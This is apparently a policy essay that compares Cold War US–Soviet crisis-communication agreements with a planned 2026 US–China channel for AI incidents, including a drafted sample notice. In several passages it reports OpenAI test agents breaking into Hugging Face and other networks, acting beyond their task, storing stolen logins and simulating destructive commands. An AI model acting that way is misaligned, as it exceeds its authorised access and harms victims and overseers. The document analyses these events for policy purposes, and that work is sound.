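Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed six agreements meant to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war. Some governed what the two governments would tell each other in an emergency. Others created routine messages and rules that officers could follow without consulting a leader, and there is better evidence that these worked. Although the negotiators were not thinking about software, an AI accident would raise the same problem they faced, because one government would have to explain an event that the other could take for an attack.

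| Agreement | What triggers a message | What it contains | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, which the text does not define | Whatever the leader wants to say | At once, with prompt delivery to the other leader |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear detonation that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained; unidentified objects or interference on warning systems; a planned launch towards the other country | Notice of the event, in no fixed format | Immediately, or in advance for launches |
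| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | An action that could endanger ships or aircraft; an incident between the two navies | A warning to sailors and pilots; information on the incident through naval attachés | Usually three to five days ahead for warnings; yearly review |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Relations that appear to carry a risk of nuclear war | Consultations, with no set content | Immediately |
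| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in other agreements, or a wish to show good will | Mostly agreed formats | As the other agreements require |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine | Planned date, launch area and impact area | At least 24 hours ahead |

### Messages for an emergency

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that the American and Soviet leaders badly needed a faster way to communicate. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, signed in June 1963, created a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. American diplomats had argued against listing in advance when leaders might use the line. They wanted to keep it for emergencies,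 such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to prevent Moscow from misunderstanding the American fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again during the 1973 war. The 1967 messages explained movements that the Soviet Union could see but might misread, and a government would need to give the same kind of explanation after an AI accident. Nobody can know what Moscow would have concluded without the messages. The two governments modernised the line in 1971, 1984 and 1988, so they evidently thought it worth keeping.

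The Accidents Measures Agreement gave leaders more specific duties. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

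Article 3 comes closest to the problem of an AI accident. It requires a government to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war, even if the government doesn't yet know the cause. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents and lets either side ask the other for information, so a government could ask about an incident without accusing the other side of causing it.

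There is little public evidence that these duties worked. Urgent notices were supposed to go mainly over the hotline, and there is no published count of them comparable to the figures for incidents at sea. The duty in Article 3 also depends on the reporting side's judgement of the danger. Officers who have just received a frightening warning may be reluctant to tell the suspected attacker what their sensors can see.

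The 1973 agreement was broader and vaguer. If relations between the superpowers, or between either of them and another country, appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, the superpowers had to "immediately enter into urgent consultations", according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1974). They could tell the United Nations and other countries about these consultations. According to the American narrative accompanying the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the agreement did not affect alliance obligations or the right of self-defence.

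Henry Kissinger, who had spent more than a year helping to negotiate the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, later called it only marginally useful. Four months after it was signed, the superpowers came close to a clash over the Arab–Israeli war. The agreement gave officials no usable threshold for consultation, no standard form and no designated contact, so a government that preferred not to consult could easily decide that the situation did not yet require it.

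### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew threateningly close to them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several passes near an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. The two navies' staffs negotiated rules to prevent such incidents in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the negotiations went quickly because they were practical and avoided political attention.

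According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the rules require ships to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance when watching one another, and use recognised signals. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and officers from the two navies meet every year to review them.

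Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites another author's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He also notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident. A book by the historian David Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to a review by the Naval Historical Foundation (2018). At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in under eight years, so either the decline continued or the two sources count different kinds of incidents.

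Some of the decline may have had other causes. Relations were improving when the navies signed the agreement, and new international rules against collisions took effect in 1977. The stronger evidence comes from years when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times around one American ship, the Harlan County. Navy leaders considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon lawyer objected because the review existed to deal with such complaints and Moscow might treat a delay as a breach.

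After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans still went to Moscow for the yearly INCSEA meeting but declined the lavish outings. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when his side raised a pattern of harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was praising his own service's diplomacy, but he admitted that Soviet complaints had led to changes too. The meetings outlasted the Soviet Union. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records one in Moscow four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

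The agreement was less useful where the two governments disagreed about which rules applied. It covered only the high seas. When two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea in early 1988 to assert a right of passage, Soviet vessels rammed both, according to a review published by Air University.

### Routine messages

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet staff would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, exchange information and discuss doctrine. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* created a narrower arrangement, in which each government set up a centre in its own capital, with a satellite link for sending documents. The centres mainly transmit notices that other treaties require, and have no role in managing crises. Some American commentators blamed the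 Reagan administration for cutting the proposal down, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet delegation insisted on the limits.

*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff at the American centre are on duty at all hours, translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies concerned. They test the line to Moscow every two hours. The centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in its first year, and the two countries later sent more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States still sent 1,182 such notices and received 891. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, but both sides kept the link running and said they would continue to announce missile launches.

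The message counts show that the centres operate, but there is little public evidence that they prevent wars, as Gottemoeller, herself the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov admit. They cite two episodes instead. On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norway's notice of its research rocket reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the defence ministry, and the launch caused a nuclear alarm.

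Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the Norwegian notice to the right people, which is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry. The 2001 message is weaker evidence, because relations were good and Moscow might have understood the alert without it.

Earlier agreements had covered only some launches, and warnings under the naval agreement did not have to name the hazard. The 1988 launch agreement filled this gap. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* prescribes a short message that also protects secrets. For a submarine launch, the sender need only identify a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a bay. It can also choose how large an impact area to declare. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another message.

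### What an AI accident would change

A notice of a missile launch can give the launch area, but an AI agent may act through rented computers in several countries. A notice about an agent would need to name the developer, the time the agent started, the network addresses it used and whether it is still running. Officials could agree in advance on a form for these details. Agreeing on when to send it would be harder, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI agents exceed their instructions in many small ways.

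The 1971 agreement covers nuclear weapons, which belong to governments, so each government can order its own officers to report a stray weapon. A government can promise to report an AI company's accidents only if domestic law requires the company to tell it about them. The reporting laws described earlier mostly apply only after serious harm, so a government could sign a notification agreement and still have no information to pass on.

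The developer may not know about the accident either. A promise to notify "immediately" would have done nothing in the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion, and it could have done harm by making silence look like evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim thinks an attack and an accident equally likely, and that a guilty government would send a false accident notice 10% of the time. If an innocent government would send a notice 60% of the time, hearing nothing raises the probability of an attack to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. But if innocent governments rarely find out in time and send a notice only 10% of the time, silence should leave the probability at 50%, and a victim who assumed the 60% rate would overestimate the chance of an attack.

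Article 5's right to ask questions would be more useful than a duty to notify. The victim's government could send times and addresses to the other government, which could pass them to its AI companies. The reply form should include the option "we do not know yet", to discourage hasty denials.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to notification than they seem. Missile designs were at least as sensitive as AI models, and the superpowers protected them by sending only what the other side needed to recognise the event. Messages between the centres are also confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. An AI notice could leave out how the model works and which customer was using it. But the victim would then have to take the explanation on trust. Radar could later confirm where a missile went, whereas most of the proof that an AI accident was unintended would remain in the company's records.

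A government could also copy the 1988 agreement by announcing dangerous AI tests beforehand. If Washington had told other governments when American companies were testing how well their agents could hack, a foreign victim would at least have known whom to ask. But companies run tests constantly, so the notices would have to be limited to the riskiest ones. A hostile state could time an attack to coincide with an announced test.

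### What the centres could lend

The working practices of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers should be more useful for AI accidents than the content of their messages. Australian officials at first overlooked OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and Norway's notice never reached the officers who needed it. A duty officer with a tested list of contacts could have prevented both failures. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that staff can send messages in an agreed format without asking their superiors to approve each one. This matters in the first hours, when senior officials are busy and anything they write may look like a political statement.

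Routine use also makes sending a form less politically risky, because it is not an admission of guilt when the office sends several a week. An AI channel left unused until the first disaster would lack this advantage, and its staff would have no experience using it when they needed it most. Regular drills could partly make up for a lack of real messages.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov would extend the centres to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, starting with notices of missile launches. They mention AI only as a source of disinformation, but their network could also carry notices about AI. They expect China would need convincing, because its government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above.

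### Incidents at Sea as a model for AI

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would cover military systems that operate without direct human control, especially at sea and in the air. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, drew on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Its list of possible measures included crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents, so it borrowed more from the Cold War hotline and accident notices than from rules of conduct.

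The naval model is attractive partly because the superpowers did not have to limit their weapons or settle their disputes, and each wanted its own crews to be safe. Professionals negotiated the rules and reviewed them together every year. Engineers and security officials from rival countries could examine AI incidents in the same way, including ones too small for ministers to discuss.

Some of the rules have counterparts in software. Agents could carry identification, as ships use signals. Developers could also bar agents from simulating destructive commands on other people's systems, which OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A victim could mistake the simulation for a real attack, as a captain could with a mock bombing run.

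Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who helped negotiate a maritime consultation agreement with China, opposed using the naval agreement as a model for one with China. Most of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese law enforcement vessels and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover. In 2009, for example, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag an American surveillance ship's cable. The gap would be much larger for AI because private companies develop most of the leading agents.

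Pedrozo also argued that Washington and Moscow had shared an interest in free navigation, while Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. Governments disagree at least as much about what they may do in one another's networks. The consultation agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998 did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane in 2001. China held the American crew for 11 days, and the special meeting to discuss the incident took place five months later. Meetings without agreed rules of conduct may therefore achieve little. Some of Pedrozo's other objections, such as his claim that an agreement would flatter a weaker Chinese navy, are outdated and have no clear bearing on AI.

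The comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that AI agents can be harder to identify than ships. Two captains who nearly collide can see each other's flags, so they know who was involved and argue only about who behaved badly. An agent carries no identification unless its developer provides it, and an agent that has slipped its controls may discard it. Captains also obey rules because their superiors can punish them, whereas OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

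The naval model is therefore best suited to military drones and unmanned ships, the cases Horowitz and Scharre had in mind, because their owners can usually be identified. The Accidents Measures Agreement is the better starting point for a stray software agent, because it lets a government report or ask about an event that nobody can yet explain.

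## The US–China AI incident channel and earlier cyber hotlines

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have said publicly who would answer a message, what would count as an incident or how quickly anyone had to report one. Some older hotlines failed over such practical details, and others because one side chose not to reply.

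### What the two governments announced

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, mentioned an "incident line" on 21 September, the day after he met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents". Trump and Xi approved the channel at the White House later that week.

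Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), dated Friday 25 September in Washington, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese account, published on Saturday, instead refers to an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

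"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording matters because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. Without a written definition, an official looking for a reason to stay silent could argue that the channel doesn't cover an incident involving an ordinary agent.

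The White House said the dialogue was already established, while the Chinese version said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. In both versions, the channel had yet to be set up. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue as part of their trade consultations and had already held a first session.

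American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising the wider relationship, while the Americans saw them as a way to manage specific risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. When the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again, the governments had gone two years without official AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this gap remarkable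 given how many incidents there had been.

Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, which should help in a crisis. But they also negotiate tariffs, and a trade dispute could interrupt their talks on AI. China has suspended contacts in protest before, including the cyber working group in 2014.

The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an American company's agent accidentally entered a Chinese defence network, officials would have to know whether to use the AI incident channel or the military one.

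### From Bessent's speech to the G20

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Azerbaijani news agency Report, quoting the official text, said that the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

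Whose model caused an incident is not always obvious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers, to investigate its break-in. If an American firm built an agent on that model and the agent got into a bank in Shanghai, Washington and Beijing could each attribute the incident to the other country, since the model was Chinese and the agent American. Making the country where the operator is based responsible for the notice would be more practical, because the operator has the logs.

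Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the United States had announced new restrictions on China's access to AI chips through overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. This wording is weaker than September's, though the difference may only reflect the reporter's caution. No clear public evidence shows that the promised November session of the dialogue took place.

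The day after the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These commitments differ in scope, since "any" decision could include a drone's choice of route, while "major" actions might mean only the start of a campaign. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

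Human control would help after an AI accident only if the person in charge could tell the accident from an attack. In 1964, US officials ordered the bombing of North Vietnam in response to a mistaken report of an attack on American ships.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The presidents still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which could leave less time to discuss the AI channel.

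### What they have left open

| Question | What officials have said | What they have apparently not said |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Which offices will run the channel, and whether staff will be on duty at night |
| What counts as an incident | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models | Whether a break-in that does no damage is serious |
| Deadline | Prompt notice | How many hours, and whether they run from the incident or from its discovery |
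| Testing the channel | Nothing; the exchange of testing methods concerns AI models | Whether the two sides will send test messages or hold drills |
| Secrecy | Nothing | Whether the recipient may publish a notice or use it in court |

Experts already disagree about which incidents should trigger a notice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country should be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Medicare intrusion would have triggered a notice.

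Triolo's threshold is better for preventing mistaken blame, since an agent that only copies files can still look like a spy. It would also produce many more notices, which could help because staff would get regular practice and a single notice would attract less attention. The governments could reserve calls between leaders for the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

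### The cyber link with Russia

The closest precedent for the channel is an American arrangement with Russia. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced that their governments would use the existing link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for urgent messages about cyber incidents. They also authorised a secure telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware.

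On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the United States used the link to warn Russia about hacking aimed at election systems. Russia reportedly acknowledged the message the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial. American officials saw no cyberattack on the vote count on election day, but nobody can show that the warning prevented one.

The equipment and staffing evidently worked, since Moscow confirmed receipt within a day, but the link could not settle the dispute because Russia did not want to admit anything. After an AI accident, the government sending the first message would often be the one that had to explain what happened, so a closer parallel is the reassurance that the State Department sent through the same centres on 11 September 2001.

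### Lists of contacts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including the United States and Russia but not China. It adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Members name contact points for cyber incidents and can ask for consultations if an incident threatens to cause political or military tension. The OSCE checks whether the contacts respond. These measures could hardly have stopped Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine, because those attacks were deliberate.

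In May 2024 the United Nations opened a similar directory, which all its members can join, and more than 100 governments had done so by the following year. They nominate diplomats, technical staff or both as contacts. The UN periodically sends test messages to see who replies, and has run a simulation for the contacts. This kind of exercise might have revealed the problem that delayed OpenAI's email in Australia.

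Listing a contact in a directory takes little effort and could provide a fallback if relations between Washington and Beijing broke down, though it does not oblige anyone to give a useful answer. China might accept the arrangement, since its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

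### American calls to China

On 25 September 2015, 11 years before the White House announced the AI channel, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for either side to use if it was unhappy with the other's response to a request for help.

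American security researchers found that break-ins by China-based groups fell sharply around that time, though the decline had begun a year earlier. Officials met for the dialogue three times by the end of 2016 and once more in 2017, after the Trump administration had reorganised it. It then lapsed. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. There is little public evidence that the hotline ever helped in an emergency. Its main purpose was to prevent delays in handling police requests, and it depended on a political agreement that did not last.

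In more dangerous moments, Chinese officials have sometimes not answered. After the mid-air collision of 1 April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to find an official who would talk to them. A common explanation is that nobody in Beijing wanted to speak before the leadership had decided what to say.

In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down on 4 February. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China chose not to take the call. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

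Both governments may have been partly right about the balloon. American officials said it carried surveillance equipment, but some reportedly thought the wind had pushed it off its planned route. China's claim of an accident was hard to believe because the balloon looked built for spying. If an AI company had military contracts, an AI agent of its that went astray would raise the same suspicion.

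In 2001 China needed a duty officer who was allowed to acknowledge a message and record the facts before the leadership had taken a position. A duty officer could not have overcome the political refusal of 2023, but a written notice would have had a better chance of getting through than a telephone call. This is because a minister can read a notice without appearing to negotiate, and technicians can check its contents while the politicians are not speaking.

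Regular use also matters, as the Risk Reduction Centers showed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency arises. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack, and recommends that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

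Some Chinese strategists distrust crisis hotlines, which they compare to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They worry that American forces might take more risks near China if they could always call afterwards. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, because a government gains little from having to report that one of its companies has lost control of an agent.

### A notice for July 2026

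Suppose that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 had instead entered a Chinese company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had noticed the same things on the same days. Suppose also that the channel existed and that OpenAI immediately told the US government whatever it learned, which no federal law required. On the evening of 20 July, Washington could have sent this notice:

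> This is a first notice. Parts of it may be wrong, and we will correct them. AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing appear to have entered the network of [company] on or around 11 July. Today OpenAI found login details for that network among files its agents had stored. OpenAI says it did not intend the agents to leave the test. Our military and intelligence agencies have told us that they did not order this activity or know about it. We do not yet know what the agents copied, whether they damaged anything or whether they entered other networks in China. We attach the network addresses the agents used and a list of accounts whose passwords the company should change. Please tell us whether these match your records, and preserve those records. We have asked OpenAI to stop the agents and keep all its logs. We will write again within 24 hours, even if we have learned nothing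 new.

The word "appear" is necessary because OpenAI could not confirm the real break-in until it compared findings with Hugging Face. Washington should include the paragraph about its agencies only after asking them.

| Date | What OpenAI could have told Washington | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | An intruder had taken control of an internal service; cyber tests had resumed | At most a general warning, as nobody had yet entered the Chinese network |
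| 11–18 July | Nothing about the intrusion | "We do not know yet", if Beijing asked |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside its own network | That a company was investigating, with no known connection to China |
| 20 July | Its agents had stored login details for the Chinese network | The notice above |
| 28 July | The agents had also entered four accounts on other services | An update on other possible victims |
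| 26 August | A detailed chronology, along with outside investigators' findings | A fuller explanation and a correction about the agents' aim |

The notice leaves out the agents' motive because outside investigators later revised OpenAI's first explanation. If Washington had repeated that explanation as fact, Beijing might have taken the correction as evidence that the Americans were changing their story.

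Until 20 July the Chinese company would have known more than Washington, so the channel might have worked faster if Beijing had asked first. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server at some point. If the Chinese company had found such a name by 14 July and Beijing had passed it on, American officials could have called OpenAI almost a week earlier. A 24-hour deadline that began when OpenAI discovered the intrusion would have saved no time.

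### Companies that do not report

A government cannot share information that a company has not given it. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American reporting laws described earlier would miss many intrusions, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add new restrictions.

The channel could even discourage reporting. A company that expects Washington to forward an embarrassing account to Beijing may delay its report until lawyers have reviewed it. The governments could reduce this fear by limiting the notice to what the victim needs to know and agreeing to keep it confidential. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

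Questions from the victim can partly make up for missing reports, because officials can call the leading AI companies without a new law. This works only if the companies answer and the victim has found something worth asking about.

### Messages that nobody believes

Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing warn that states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A country that already suspects an attack may dismiss a notice that the incident was an accident as a cover story.

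A notice could be more convincing if it arrives before the victim finds the intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim would consider an attack and an accident equally likely. Before the victim finds the intrusion, an innocent government might send a notice 40% of the time and a guilty one only 4% of the time, because the notice would reveal its operation. Receiving a notice would then reduce the probability of an attack to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. After the victim makes a public accusation, a guilty government has much more reason to claim an accident. If innocent governments then send a notice 90% of the time and guilty ones 45% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.45), or about 33%.

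OpenAI's email to Australia was late, but it arrived before Services Australia had found the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after Hugging Face had called in law enforcement. A government in OpenAI's position would have been easier to believe in the Australian case, because it would have disclosed the intrusion before the victim found it.

Details that the victim can check also help. The Chinese company could compare the addresses in the notice with its own logs within hours. A match would show that the sender knew about the intrusion, but a government that had carried out the attack would know the addresses too. Evidence that the agents had been taking a test would better support the claim of an accident, and OpenAI would have to supply it.

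### Using the channel to deceive

A government that had ordered an attack could send a false accident notice to delay retaliation. It could also ask innocent-sounding questions to find out how much the victim had detected. Confidential notices might make such deception easier, because outside experts could not examine them.

A false notice carries risks for the sender. The notice would have to name a company, whose staff might contradict the story or leak the truth. If the victim exposed the lie, the sender would lose a channel that it might need after a real accident. These risks may not deter a government that is about to start a war, but they should discourage governments from using false notices to cover up routine spying.

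The victim can protect itself by revealing little in its questions. An intruder already knows which addresses it used and when, so the victim can mention a few of them without showing how it detected the rest. It should also keep blocking the intruder after a notice arrives. If the sender claims to have stopped its agent, the victim can check by watching its own network for further activity.

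## Proposals for independent attribution and for verification before response

A government that receives notice of an AI accident still has to decide whether to believe it. Since 2014, several groups have proposed an international body that would investigate digital attacks and publish its findings, so that a victim would not have to rely on the accused government's word or its own suspicions. Nobody has set one up. The proposals also assume that the incident was an attack, so a body built on them could identify the right country but miss that nobody there had intended harm.

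### Three designs for an investigator

The Atlantic Council published an early proposal of this kind in 2014. In *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, Healey, Mallery and colleagues looked for ways companies and researchers could reduce misunderstandings between states without waiting for a treaty. The report grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 16 countries, supported by a NATO science programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *2014 Year in Review*. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) write in *Stateless Attribution* that governments would take part in the investigating body that the report proposed, and that the body might also help enforce its own findings.

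Microsoft made a similar proposal in June 2016. Charney, English and colleagues (2016), in *From Articulation to Implementation*, complained that attackers could deny everything and point to the lack of proof. In CyberScoop's summary of the remedy, technical experts from governments and companies around the world would work by consensus to produce a peer-reviewed technical attribution. The proposal was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Microsoft's *Policy recommendation* says that governments and companies would supply the evidence. In effect, the standard of proof would have been agreement among the reviewers.

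In April 2017 Microsoft published an outline of an attribution organization as part of its campaign for a "Digital Geneva Convention", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal* (2017). Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* left the details to further debate. Microsoft's president welcomed a declaration by the G7, a group of large democracies, but noted that it stressed each state's ability to judge for itself (Smith, 2017). That preference may help explain why the proposal went no further.

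Microsoft also paid for the RAND study, in which Davis and colleagues disagreed with the company about who should belong to the attribution body. They propose a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations, with no government members. They argue that governments often withhold the intelligence behind their accusations, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations.

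Under the plan, a victim applies to the consortium and opens its networks and logs to investigators. The consortium chooses its cases, and a minority of members could be enough to accept one. A team, usually of fewer than ten people, examines the technical evidence, giving less weight to clues that are easy to fake. Members analyse the evidence separately before seeking a consensus, and colleagues then look for flaws in the draft. After giving those concerned a chance to respond, the consortium publishes its evidence, level of confidence and any minority opinion, but recommends no punishment. If the evidence is too weak, it can declare that only government intelligence could settle the case.

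Several of these rules would have to change for an AI accident. Only the victim can request an investigation, so a wrongly accused state could not ask the consortium to clear it. Investigators would rely heavily on the victim's logs, which cannot show what somebody had told the agent to do. The suggested members include Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The plan would let Microsoft recuse itself from a case about OpenAI's agents, but many of the best experts may have similar ties. The consortium would also need to be able to find that nobody intended the incident.

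The consortium was never created either, though the idea is still discussed. Grindal, Kuerbis and Badiei argue in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* that new institutions could be more credible than one country accusing its adversary. Kenny (2020), in *International Accountability Mechanisms*, summarises a London workshop on whether such a mechanism was legally and politically feasible, and the lawyers Shany and Schmitt (2020) took up the idea in *An international attribution mechanism for hostile cyber operations*. According to the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026), experts in Geneva were still discussing this spring how to hold states accountable.

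### How long real inquiries take

Davis and colleagues drew lessons from inquiries into physical attacks, where investigators also faced complicated evidence and hostile denials. One of the fastest inquiries examined the sinking of the Cheonan, a South Korean warship, which killed 46 sailors in March 2010. South Korean and foreign experts recovered parts of a torpedo and blamed North Korea after 55 days. Unlike the court that examined the Maine, this inquiry had outside specialists and pieces of a weapon, but North Korea still denied responsibility.

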